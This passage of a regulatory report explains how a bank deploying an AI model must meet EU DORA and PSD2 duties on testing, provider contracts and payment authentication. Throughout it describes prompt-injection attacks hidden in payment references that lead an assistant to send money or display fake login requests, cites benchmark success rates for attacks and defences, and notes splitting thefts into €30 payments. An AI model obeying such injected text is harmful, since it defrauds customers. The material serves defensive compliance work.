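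Article 9 requires network connections that the bank can cut instantly to prevent an attack from spreading. An assistant that nobody can disconnect quickly would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, although the article does not expressly require an off switch for a chatbot. Separate switches for the payment tool, the transaction data and the whole assistant would let the bank disconnect only what it needs to. Customers should still be able to pay through the ordinary app while the assistant is off, because Article 11 requires plans for keeping critical or important functions running. The bank must test these plans at least once a year.

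Articles 12 to 14 add duties on backup, learning and communication. A bank should keep a working earlier version of the assistant's instructions and settings, keep track of newly published attacks, train staff and have a plan for telling customers about serious vulnerabilities where appropriate.

### Testing before launch and after every change

The technical standards require the bank to test and approve every ICT system before use and after maintenance. These tests must include security tests for systems exposed to the internet. Articles 24 and 25 of DORA also require a continuing test programme. Testers can be employees or outsiders but must be independent. The bank must fix the weaknesses they find and check that the fixes work. Systems that support critical or important functions need appropriate tests at least once a year.

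DORA lists source code reviews, scenario-based tests and penetration tests among its suitable testing methods. Conventional scanners look for known software flaws and will not reveal which wording can mislead a model, so a bank also needs people or programs that write prompt injections. The technical standards generally require a test environment separate from the live one, with customer data anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised. Unlike Positive Security's testers, the bank can send thousands of suspicious transfers to invented accounts there.

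Each of the three variants can serve as a test scenario. Testers should repeat every attack because a model may respond differently to the same text, and they should reword attacks that fail. They should also record whether a later control, such as the confirmation screen, prevented harm after the model followed the injected text.

The technical standards' change management rules cover all changes to software and security parameters. A new model version or payment tool clearly counts, and a bank would be wise to treat edits to the assistant's standing instructions the same way. Someone other than the person requesting the change must approve it, and the bank must be able to reverse it if it fails.

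### Threat-led tests on live systems

Some banks must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers against live systems. Authorities select these banks based on their importance to the financial sector and their risk profile. Under Article 26, the banks must test at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval. Each test covers several or all of a bank's critical or important functions, and the authority validates the bank's proposed scope. An assistant that supports a function in that scope is therefore a likely target.

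Banks under the European Central Bank's direct supervision must use external testers. Other banks can use internal testers with the authority's approval but must bring in external ones every three tests. Article 27 sets standards for the testers' expertise and insurance. To test an assistant, testers could send crafted transfers to accounts they hold, so that no real customer sees the attack. Suppliers may have to take part, and where a test could harm a supplier's other customers, several banks can share a pooled test. After the test, the bank gives the authority a summary of the findings and its plans for fixing them. These tests may be three years apart, while an assistant's model may change several times a year, so the ordinary tests will matter more for most assistants.

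### BaFin's guidance for each stage of the life cycle

The most detailed supervisory text on applying DORA to AI is *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, which the German regulator BaFin issued on 18 December 2025. BaFin classes the AI model itself as software and therefore as an ICT asset, so DORA's rules on inventory, testing and changes apply to it. The guidance does not cover threat-led testing or the simplified regime for certain small firms.

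BaFin describes the document as voluntary help that sets no supervisory expectations. The law firm Jones Day, in its summary *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), instead tells firms to expect closer scrutiny and to embed AI fully in their existing ICT controls. A bank could depart from BaFin's examples without breaking the law, but the DORA articles that BaFin cites are still binding. A sensible bank would record why it chose a different measure.

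An appendix contains a case study of an assistant that helps a financial firm's employees write texts, emails and presentations. The table lists BaFin's main suggestions from the case study and how they might apply to an assistant for customers.

| Stage | BaFin's suggestions | Application to a customer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining data | Classify data by confidentiality, limit access by role, mask sensitive details | Retrieve only the logged-in customer's records and only the necessary fields |
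| Developing the model | Vet training data and reference material, keep earlier versions, design tests for the specific use | Vet product documents; treat payment references as potentially hostile |
| Deployment | Isolate the assistant, encrypt its connections, review its interfaces to other systems | Have separate software check every tool call |
| Operation | Monitor interactions, detect anomalies, have people review security-critical answers | Require customers to confirm payments outside the chat; have staff investigate alerts |
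| Maintenance | Install updates, simulate attacks, prepare an incident plan, commission outside audits | Repeat the injection tests after each change |
| Retirement | Delete data and old conversations, close access | Also revoke the assistant's access to accounts and tools, and keep the records that other laws require |

In the case study, BaFin names prompt injection and gives the example of a web page with hidden instructions. Its specific remedies are tools that explain the model's answers, staff training, and studying how different prompts affect the model so that the firm can set suitable limits. The first two would do little for a bank's customers, who receive no training and have no reason to ask for an explanation of an answer that looks normal. Vetting reference material also has limits, because a bank cannot approve every payment reference before the assistant reads it. BaFin's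 more general suggestions are more useful here, especially human approval and restricting language models in systems that support critical or important functions.

BaFin also warns that suppliers may change a model without notice, which makes testing harder. A bank could then be running an assistant that differs from the one it approved. Contract terms can help, and the bank can also run a fixed set of test questions every day and investigate when the answers change.

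### How often attacks succeed against protected assistants

Much of the evidence on financial tasks comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 simulated environment with separate sets of tasks for banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. Each trial pairs a legitimate request with an attacker's goal, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains. An attack succeeds if the tool calls and the final state of the environment show that the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The banking set is small. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) used 144 banking test cases for each kind of attack.

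Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's tool calls from outside the model, produced the most encouraging result for banks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it reduced the success rate of attacks on the banking tasks from 19% to 1.9%. An attack rewritten to defeat Progent succeeded in 3.7% of cases, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The agent completed only about 32% of the banking tasks under attack, with or without Progent. The researchers wrote the rewritten attack by hand, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

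Filters were less effective against adaptive attacks, which change in response to failure. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the filter PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model. The filter stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks still succeeded in 13.2% of the banking cases. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

In the same study, attacks succeeded more often when users left more to the agent. With an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no defence, 66.7% of attacks on banking tasks succeeded when the user left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the request specified everything. This favours an assistant that accepts specific requests such as "pay €900 to my saved landlord" over one that accepts open-ended ones such as "deal with this invoice".

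Strong separation of data from instructions can also make an assistant less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), published in November, compared several defences on newly generated attacks, 17.5% of which succeeded without any defence. CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions from the user's request before outside data can influence them, reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and kept task completion at 90%. Two other defences brought no improvement. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a sample of about 40 cases, so the gap between CaMeL and PromptArmor may be only two successful attacks. None of the older test cases in the comparison succeeded, even without a defence, so a bank that tested only with those would have been falsely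 reassured.

Larger tests outside finance had similar results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including some against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested several families of models, found an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed rules did. A bank should therefore define what counts as a successful attack before it compares its own figures with published ones.

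*BrowseSafe++* (2026) attacked seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. Revised injections succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant agent, Sonnet 5, and 95% against the least resistant. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 41% of tasks, compared with 8% for attacks that had to change something in an application. If banking assistants behave similarly, the false messages in variants B and C will be harder to prevent than the unwanted payment in variant A.

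These percentages do not predict how many of a bank's customers would lose money. A benchmark averages many attacks, but a criminal who finds one reliable wording can reuse it. Sending one cent to each of 10,000 customers costs €100, and an attack that worked on 1.9% of them would affect 190 people.

### What DORA can require when no defence is complete

Article 9 of DORA requires a bank to minimise the impact of ICT risk through appropriate tools and procedures, and the technical standards allow for some remaining risk. The bank must take measures to bring risk within its tolerance. It must list the risks it accepts, justify each one and review the list at least once a year, checking whether better defences have become available. A bank can therefore lawfully launch an assistant that an attacker may sometimes fool, provided it has assessed the remaining risk and someone with the authority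 has accepted it.

The bank sets its own risk tolerance, but a high tolerance does not cancel its duty to limit access or its duties under payment law, and supervisors can examine its reasoning. A bank would struggle to justify letting a model send money without separate confirmation, because such confirmation is well understood, fairly cheap and effective even after the model has been manipulated. No equally dependable control exists for false statements in the chat. The bank can restrict links and password requests, monitor the answers and keep the feature narrow, but variant C will probably remain on its list of accepted risks.

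Under the proportionality principle in Article 4, the measures depend on the bank's size and overall risk profile and on the nature, scale and complexity of its services. According to BaFin, self-service assistants that are fully under human supervision and take no part in decisions need fewer controls than AI in critical or important functions. Even a customer assistant that only answers questions fits the first group poorly, because nobody at the bank reads its answers before customers do.

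A small bank can reasonably run fewer tests and keep shorter documents than a large one. But its customers can lose just as much in a single theft, so small size is a weak reason to omit the confirmation screen. If the bank cannot afford to test a payment tool properly, it can launch the assistant without that tool. Article 16 offers a simplified regime only to listed categories, such as certain exempted payment institutions, and ordinary small banks are not listed.

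A successful attack does not by itself prove that a bank breached DORA. The bank's position will depend largely on whether it had considered that kind of attack, tested for it with varied wording and limited the damage. It will need records from before the attack to show that it did so.

### Documents that show the work was done

The technical standards allow banks to reuse existing documents, so a bank can cover many of these items in records it already keeps. Supplier contracts and incident reports have their own requirements.

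| Document | What it should contain for the assistant | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Board decision and training record | Approved risk tolerance, budget, responsible people | DORA 5 and 6 |
| Classification of the function | Reasons why the assistant does or does not support a critical or important function | DORA 8 |
| Inventory and data-flow map | Model version, instructions, tools, data fields and who can write to each | DORA 8; standards 4 |
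| Risk assessment | Likelihood and impact of attacks such as variants A to C, with the chosen measures | DORA 8; standards 3 |
| List of accepted risks | Justification, person who accepted each risk, date of next review | Standards 3 |
| Access policy and security design | Limits on data and tools, separation of data from instructions, link rules, confirmation screen | DORA 9; standards 16 and 21 |
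| Test plan and results | Attack wordings, number of attempts, success rates, fixes and retests | DORA 24 and 25; standards 16 |
| Change record | Model updates and edited instructions, with approvals and a way back | DORA 9; standards 17 |
| Monitoring plan | Logged events, alert thresholds, staff who respond | DORA 10; standards 12 and 23 |
| Switch-off and recovery plan | Who can disable which function, and results of practice runs | DORA 9 and 11; standards 26 |
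| Threat-led test file, if the bank must run such tests | Validated scope, findings, remediation plan, attestation | DORA 26 and 27 |
| Review of the risk framework | Weaknesses found, corrective measures and deadlines | DORA 6; standards 27 |

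## Contracting with the model provider

A bank needs some help from the model provider to meet its DORA duties, because the provider decides when the model changes and who may inspect the servers it runs on. But under Article 28(1), a bank that uses outside ICT services must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for complying with DORA and with financial services law. In variant A, where the assistant sent €900 to a stranger, the bank could not excuse itself to its supervisor because another company had built the model. Whether the bank can recover the money from that company is a separate question of contract law.

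DORA prescribes much of the contract's content, but supervisors enforce those rules against the bank. A provider that dislikes the required clauses can usually decline to sell. The bank should therefore raise these clauses before its developers build an assistant around one model.

### Is a hosted model an ICT service?

Article 3 of DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services provided to users through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted model fits this definition because it runs on the provider's servers and may answer the bank's software thousands of times a day. This is true even if the bank pays by use and has made no long-term commitment. A live assistant counts as "ongoing", though an afternoon's trial with invented data might not.

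Open-weight models are models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds, for anyone to download. A downloaded file is hardly a service if the publisher does nothing further for the bank. Servers that the bank rents to run the model are an ICT service, however, and so is a paid support contract. If the bank buys a finished assistant from a software company, DORA first regulates the bank's contract with that company, and the model provider is further down the supply chain.

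### Does the assistant support a critical or important function?

If the model provider's service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include additional clauses, and the bank must have an exit plan and inform its supervisor of the planned contract in good time. A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially harm the bank's finances or the soundness or continuity of its services, or if its defective performance would materially impair the bank's legal compliance.

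The first case is a read-only assistant, which lists transactions and explains fees but cannot act. An outage does little harm, and a wrong answer about a fee is unlikely to threaten the bank's compliance as a whole. Variant B makes a non-critical classification harder to defend, because a read-only assistant can display a fake login request, and the same attack on thousands of customers would raise doubts about the bank's security. A bank that has blocked outside links and keeps strangers' text out of most answers can probably still defend that classification.

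Whether an assistant supports a critical or important function can change even if the software stays the same. If the bank closes its telephone line and the assistant becomes the main way to report a stolen card, an outage leaves customers exposed. Article 28(3) of DORA requires the bank to tell its supervisor when a function has become critical or important.

For an assistant that can make payments, defective performance matters more than an outage. Customers can still pay through the ordinary app during an outage, but an assistant that sends money without valid consent could put the bank in breach of payment law many times in one day. The bank might reply that the model only fills in a payment order, which the customer then confirms on a separate screen, so a manipulated model would produce a wrong draft and no payment. This argument is serious, but it depends on customers reading the screen,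 and a supervisor may treat the whole process from request to payment as one function. It is safer to negotiate the fuller contract at the start, because a provider has little reason to grant audit rights once the assistant is live.

### Checks before signing

Article 28(4) requires the bank to determine whether the function is critical or important, confirm that it meets the supervisory conditions for contracting, assess the risks, investigate the provider and look for conflicts of interest. A conflict could arise if the provider also sells its own shopping or payment assistant and would benefit from seeing how the bank's customers spend. The provider must also comply with appropriate information security standards. For critical or important functions, the bank has to consider whether the provider uses the most up-to-date and highest-quality standards.

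Much of this resembles the purchase of any software, but a language model calls for some extra questions:

- How long does the provider keep the bank's prompts and the model's answers, and can its staff read them?
- Does it train models on them?
- Will it share the results of its own prompt-injection tests?
- How much notice does it give before it retires a version?

BaFin suggests that a firm's rules for outside services take account of a risk assessment, the supplier's own advice and the firm's measures to reduce the risk. It also observes that many firms base their rules for using AI on how critical the data are and where the supplier stores and processes them. A bank could, for instance, send questions about fees to a provider outside the EU but withhold account data.

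Ordinary failures deserve as much attention as attacks. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks began with outside suppliers, and that relatively few of the major incidents were malicious. Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026) gives a higher share, taken from the first annual report under DORA. The figures cover different kinds of event, but both are large enough to justify planning for a provider that stops working.

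### Concentration on a few providers

For critical or important functions, Article 29 requires the bank to consider whether it could easily replace the provider and whether it already has several contracts with the same provider or closely connected providers. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using more than one supplier.

A bank's list of contracts may not show the risk of depending on a single model. The bank could buy its assistant, call-centre software and fraud alerts from three different companies whose products all run on the same model. One outage would disable all three, and one newly discovered attack wording might work on each of them. To detect this shared dependence, the bank has to ask its software suppliers which models they use.

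A developer may need only a few days to connect a different model, but the bank's test results do not carry over. The new model may resist attacks that worked on the old one and be vulnerable to different ones, so the bank has to repeat its prompt-injection tests and often rewrite its instructions. A realistic estimate of how easily the bank could switch includes that work.

Article 29 also covers providers outside the EU. The bank must consider whether they comply with EU data protection rules, whether it could effectively enforce the law in their country, and what would happen to its data if they became insolvent. Whether DORA treats the provider as foreign depends on which company signs the contract. A contract with an Irish subsidiary of an American AI company is a contract with an EU provider, but if the American parent runs the servers, the bank has to examine the parent as a subcontractor.

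### The register of information

Every bank must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services, separating those that support critical or important functions from the rest. A bank that heads a group must also keep one for the group. At least once a year, each bank must report to its supervisor how many new contracts it has concluded, with which categories of provider, and for which services and functions. The supervisor can ask for the full register at any time.

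Supervisors use the registers both to check individual banks and to identify critical suppliers. The EU agencies began their search for these suppliers by collecting data from the registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). If a bank reaches a model through a cloud platform and records only the platform, it is harder for the authorities to see how much the sector depends on the model's developer. The bank in the running example should be able to show, from its register and supporting files, who supplies the assistant, who developed the model, which company runs it and in which country.

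### What the contract must contain

Article 30 requires the parties to set out their rights and obligations, along with the service levels, in one written document that both can keep in durable form. Terms spread over several web pages that the provider can replace at any time do not meet this requirement. The table compares DORA's list with wording that a bank should reject or supplement. The list does not include liability caps or indemnities.

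| Subject | What DORA requires | Wording that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| **All contracts, Article 30(2)** | | |
| Service | Complete description, including whether the provider may subcontract services for critical functions | Access to the provider's models in general, with no version named |
| Location | Countries where the provider delivers the service and processes and stores data; notice before a change | Processing wherever the provider or its partners have facilities |
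| Data | Protection of data, and their return in an accessible format after termination or insolvency | Deletion on termination with no opportunity to export |
| Service levels | A description, including later revisions | Service "as available" |
| Incidents | Help free of charge or at a price agreed in advance | Help at hourly rates that the provider quotes after the incident |
| Authorities | Full cooperation with the bank's supervisors and with the authorities that handle failing banks | Cooperation only under a court order |
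| Termination | Termination rights and minimum notice periods | The provider can leave at once, but the bank cannot |
| Training | Conditions for the provider's part in the bank's security training | No mention |
| **Also for critical or important functions, Article 30(3)** | | |
| Performance | Precise quantitative and qualitative targets | A monthly availability target alone |
| Warnings | Notice of developments that could materially affect the service | A web page of updates that the bank must check for itself |
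| Continuity and security | Tested contingency plans and an appropriate level of security | A promise of reasonable efforts |
| Threat-led tests | Full cooperation | A ban on attempts to get around the model's safeguards |
| Audit | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit for the bank, its appointed auditor and the supervisor | A yearly certificate or a summary of someone else's audit |
| Exit | A transition period during which the service continues | Service that ends on the day of termination |

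Audit rights are likely to cause the most argument. A provider with thousands of customers will not want each of them inspecting its data centre, and an inspection for one bank could expose another's data. Under DORA, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance where an audit would affect other customers' rights, and the bank may use a pool of auditors. The bank must decide in advance, according to the risk, how often it will audit and what it will examine. A certificate can contribute to the audit, but a contract that offers only a certificate does not give the bank the right that Article 30 requires.

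An audit of a language model also has limits. An inspector can check who has access to the servers, how long the provider keeps conversations and how it approves changes, but cannot tell from the weights whether the model would obey hostile instructions in a payment reference. The bank has to attack the model to test that, and the contract should expressly allow it to do so. Many acceptable-use rules are written to stop abuse, and a bank that ran thousands of prompt injections under a general ban could lose its access in the middle of a test.

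DORA also sets out when the bank must be able to end the contract. The grounds include a significant breach by the provider, evidence that the provider's ICT risk management is weak, and circumstances that prevent the supervisor from supervising the bank effectively. When negotiating, both sides must consider using any standard clauses that public authorities have developed for the service.

A provider may refuse to negotiate with a small bank. The bank can then look for a cloud platform that already offers the required clauses, run an open-weight model, or restrict the assistant to functions that need only the shorter list of clauses. The principle of proportionality affects how thoroughly the bank must manage the risk, but Article 30 contains no general exception for banks with little bargaining power.

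### When the provider changes the model

DORA does not mention unannounced model changes, so the bank has to rely on more general provisions for protection. Article 28(7) requires that the bank be able to terminate the contract when monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the service's performance, including material changes. Article 30 requires the contract to set out service levels and cover revisions to them. For critical or important functions, the provider must also report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels.

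The usefulness of that last duty depends on the service levels in the contract. If the provider promises only 99.9% availability, it need not report an update that makes the model easier to manipulate, because the update does not affect availability. The bank should therefore add targets for the model's behaviour, such as a minimum share of correct answers on a fixed set of test questions. It can also require the provider to keep a named version available for a minimum period and to announce its retirement several months ahead.

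The notice clause should define a change to include those that leave the model's weights the same. The provider can alter a filter, add hidden instructions of its own or send some requests to a smaller and cheaper model, and each of these can change the assistant's answers.

Providers reasonably object to long notice periods, because they should fix a dangerous flaw the day it is discovered, and a bank that insisted on three months' warning would prolong its own exposure. The contract can make an exception for urgent security fixes, allowing them immediately but requiring notice the same day. The bank then runs its tests immediately and switches off the payment tool if the results are worse.

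A provider's notice of a change helps only if it reaches the right people at the bank. Article 5 requires the bank to assign one person to monitor its ICT contracts or to make a member of senior management responsible for overseeing them. The board must also have channels for learning about planned material changes at suppliers and how these could affect critical or important functions. If the provider emailed its notice to a developer's account that nobody reads, the bank would be in breach even though the provider had met its own duty.

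### Models reached through other companies

Many banks will buy access to a model indirectly, either through a cloud platform that offers models from several developers or through a software company whose assistant uses such a platform. In the second case, a customer's question may pass through three companies before the answer returns.

The bank needs to know whether the platform or the model's developer handles the data. Some platforms may run a copy of the model on their own servers, so the developer never receives the conversation. Others may forward the request to the developer, which is then clearly a subcontractor. A developer that only licensed the model to the platform is harder to classify, because it provides no continuing service to the bank, but the bank still depends on it for corrections and new versions. Article 29 requires the bank to assess whether a long or complex chain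 of subcontractors would prevent the bank from monitoring the service or the supervisor from supervising the bank.

Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 adds subcontracting rules for services that support critical or important functions. Before allowing subcontracting, the bank must assess the risks and whether the provider can select and monitor its subcontractors properly. The contract must specify which services the provider may subcontract and under what conditions. The provider must tell the bank about material changes to its subcontracting chain early enough for the bank to assess them, and the bank must be able to terminate the contract if the provider makes a change despite the bank's objection. For example, if a cloud platform planned to move the model from its own servers to the developer's, it should tell the bank before sending any account data there.

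BaFin based its guidance on AI partly on this regulation, and Jones Day advises firms to reassess their cloud outsourcing in light of that guidance. According to QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*, BaFin stresses dependence on single vendors, the portability of models and training data, audit rights and credible exit plans. A bank that leaves its provider cannot take a closed model with it, but it can make sure that it owns and can export its instructions, test cases, logs and any fine-tuning examples, which together represent much of the work of building the assistant.

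### Three ways to obtain a model

| | Control | Cost | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with the model provider | Short chain; the bank negotiates with the company that changes the model, but that company controls the versions | Payment by use, little initial investment; legal work to obtain the DORA clauses | The bank needs a new contract, some new code and a full round of tests |
| Model through a cloud platform | An existing platform contract may already cover audit and location; less influence over the developer | Payment by use, possibly with the platform's margin; less new legal work | Changing to another model on the platform is fairly easy; leaving the platform is hard if other systems run there |
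| Open-weight model run by the bank | The bank chooses the version and approves every change; it also has to secure and maintain everything | Specialist staff and hardware or rented servers, even when few customers use the assistant | The bank can keep the model and move it to other servers, if the licence allows |

A small bank that already has a suitable cloud contract will probably find the platform the most practical choice, although using it increases the bank's dependence on a supplier it may already rely on heavily. Running an open-weight model makes more sense for a large bank with steady traffic and its own specialists. The bank avoids unannounced changes because the model file on its servers stays the same. However, it must notice new attacks and correct the model itself, because no outside company does this for it.

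For critical or important functions, Article 28(8) requires a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan. The plan must let the bank leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the continuity and quality of its services. The bank could keep a second model ready, perhaps an open-weight one. It must test this model as thoroughly as the first, or an attacker could benefit from an outage that moves customers to a weaker assistant. A simpler plan is to switch the assistant off and direct customers to the ordinary menus. This works as long as the bank has kept those menus, and enough telephone staff, to serve everyone who had switched to the assistant.

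### EU oversight of critical suppliers

A bank has limited power over a supplier on which the whole sector depends, so DORA also places critical suppliers under EU oversight. Before designating a supplier as critical, the EU authorities for banking (EBA), insurance (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA) must consider how a large failure would affect financial services, how important the firms that use the supplier are, how far those firms rely on it, directly or through subcontractors, for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it.

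The agencies published the first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, it includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data-centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) notes that some unlisted companies could arguably meet the criteria too. The agencies must update the list every year, but in early December 2026 the first one still appeared to be the latest.

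No company whose main business is developing AI models is on the EU's list of critical technology providers. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic are absent. Google is a partial exception, because it develops its own models and sells access to them through its listed cloud business. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining. A company can apply for designation itself, and the supervisory agencies then have six months to decide.

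One of the three agencies acts as lead overseer for each listed supplier. It can demand documents, carry out investigations and inspections, and recommend changes to security, contract terms or subcontracting. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €274,000 a day, or €50 million over six months.

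The penalty does not apply to a supplier that rejects a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation. National supervisors then inform banks of the risks and, as a last resort, can order them to suspend or end their use of the service. A bank could therefore lose its assistant because of a dispute between its supplier and an EU agency, which is another reason to test the exit plan.

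Distance and staffing also limit the oversight. A listed supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or banks may no longer use it. Inspectors can visit premises outside the EU only if the supplier agrees and the local authority does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of supervisors at about 30, fewer than two per company.

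The overseer examines how a listed supplier manages ICT risk in general. It does not test whether a particular bank's assistant would follow instructions hidden in a payment reference, and a supplier's place on the list does not mean the overseer has approved it. The bank keeps all its own duties, including due diligence and the contract clauses, and must take account of the risks the overseer has identified.

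### Guidance from the ECB and the EBA

DORA requires banks to have a written policy on the use of outside providers for services that support critical or important functions. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773 (European Union, 2024), which is binding, specifies what the policy must contain. A guide on outsourcing cloud services, published by the European Central Bank (ECB) in July 2025, explains how ECB supervisors understand DORA's requirements for these services and describes good practice, but it is not binding. The guide is aimed at banks that the ECB supervises directly, and they should expect questions based on it if their assistant runs on a cloud platform.

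The EBA's guidelines on third-party risk cover services that DORA does not. The final version, published on 18 September 2026, replaces the 2019 guidelines on outsourcing. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidelines deal with services other than ICT and extend beyond outsourcing to other arrangements with outside suppliers. The contract for the model therefore falls under DORA. If the assistant passes difficult conversations to an outside call centre, however, the work of the call centre's staff may fall under the EBA guidelines, while any software it supplies to the bank falls under DORA. A single contract covering staff and software would need to satisfy both sets of rules.

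## Authenticating payments that pass through the assistant

Whichever model a bank uses, payment law requires it to check that the customer is the person making a payment. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2, sets the basic rule, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details, including the exemptions. Neither text mentions AI, and both are written on the assumption that a person reads a screen before money leaves the account.

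### When the customer must authenticate

Article 97 of PSD2 requires strong customer authentication when the payer accesses a payment account online, initiates an electronic payment, or carries out any remote action that may imply a risk of payment fraud or other abuse. The last category is open-ended. It can include adding a payee, registering a new phone for approvals, or raising a spending limit, because each makes a later theft easier.

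The two elements must produce an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. Customers often don't see this code because the bank's app generates and sends it when they touch the fingerprint sensor. After at most five failed attempts in a row, the bank must block further attempts, at least temporarily. It must also end online access after five minutes without activity by the payer. An assistant that spends ten minutes comparing bills probably can't keep the session open, because its activity is not the payer's.

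Typing "yes, go ahead" in the chat does not count as authentication. It shows that someone is using an open session, but the words are not something only the customer knows, has or is. The bank should not collect passwords or codes in the chat either, since Article 97 also requires it to protect their confidentiality.

### How dynamic linking works

For remote electronic payments, authentication must link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee. This is called dynamic linking. The regulation prescribes the result and leaves the method to the bank. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to pay their landlord €900. In one possible design, the payment then goes through these steps:

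1. The model calls the payment tool, and the bank's server stores the payee, account number and amount as a draft order.
2. The server sends these stored details to an approval screen in the app.
3. The customer reads them and gives a fingerprint, which unlocks a secret key on the phone.
4. The phone calculates a code from the key, the payee, the amount and a number that it never uses again.
5. The server checks the code against the stored order and sends the money only if they agree.

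The code becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes after the customer approves the payment. A customer can approve several payments at once, but the code must then be specific to their total amount and to the payees. The assistant could therefore prepare a month's bills for the customer to approve with a single fingerprint, provided the screen lists every payee.

Article 5 of the regulation also requires the bank to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information the payer sees throughout authentication. A summary written by the model cannot meet this requirement, because hidden text could change what the model writes.

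The approval screen must also be technically separate from the chat, because code like that in Positive Security's test could redraw a confirmation box on the same web page. If the chat and the approval screen run on the same phone, Article 9 requires measures against the phone being compromised, including separate secure environments for the software.

### Exemptions and their thresholds

The regulation allows banks to omit authentication in certain cases. These exemptions are the most relevant to an assistant:

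- **Account information:** the balance, or payments from the last 90 days, unless this is the customer's first online access or more than 180 days have passed since the customer last authenticated for it.
- **Trusted payees:** payments to anyone on a list that the customer has created, with no limit on the amount. Creating or changing the list requires authentication.
- **Recurring payments:** later payments in a series with the same amount and the same payee. The customer must authenticate when creating or changing the series and for the first payment.
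- **Own accounts:** transfers between accounts that the same person holds at the same bank.
- **Small payments:** up to €30 each, as long as earlier payments since the last authentication do not exceed €100 in total or, alternatively, five in number.
- **Low-risk payments:** up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the bank's fraud rate. For credit transfers, the €500 threshold requires a fraud rate of at most 0.005%, or half a cent per €100 transferred.

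For low-risk payments, the bank must also analyse each transaction in real time and find no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or a known fraud scenario. Auditors must check its method and fraud figures at least once a year. After the attacks published in 2026, a bank would struggle to treat a payment to a new payee as low-risk if the assistant had just read text written by a stranger.

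None of these exemptions covers the €900 payment in variant A. The amount is too high to count as a small or low-risk payment, and the customer had never put the stranger on a list of trusted payees. The bank therefore had to authenticate the customer, and because it failed to do so, it will generally bear the loss.

An attacker who knew the thresholds could manipulate the assistant into making payments of €30 each, taking somewhat more than €100 from each customer before the bank had to require authentication. The exemptions are optional, so a bank can prevent this by requiring authentication for every order that the assistant drafts, while keeping the small-payment exemption for orders that customers enter themselves.

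### Five actions and what the customer approves

The table applies these rules to five things an assistant might do. When a payment needs authentication, the law requires the bank to make the customer aware of the payee and amount. Many of the other details in the table are good design rather than express legal requirements.

| Action | When authentication is mandatory | What the customer should see and approve | Where |
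|---|---|---|---|
| Reading balances | At first access, after 180 days, and for payments older than 90 days | The login; no approval for each question | The app's login screen |
| Adding a payee | Always for a trusted payee; for others, if adding them creates a fraud risk | Name and full account number, with a separate choice about trusted status | Approval screen outside the chat |
| Preparing a payment | Before the bank sends the money, unless an exemption applies | Payee, account number, amount and result of the name check | Approval screen outside the chat |
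| Paying a trusted payee | Not mandatory | Payee and amount; one tap is enough | Confirmation screen outside the chat |
| Paying under a standing mandate | When the customer creates or changes a series of equal payments, and for the first payment; otherwise for each payment without an exemption | Payee, amount or upper limit, frequency and end date | Approval screen at the start; a notice in the app after each exempt payment |

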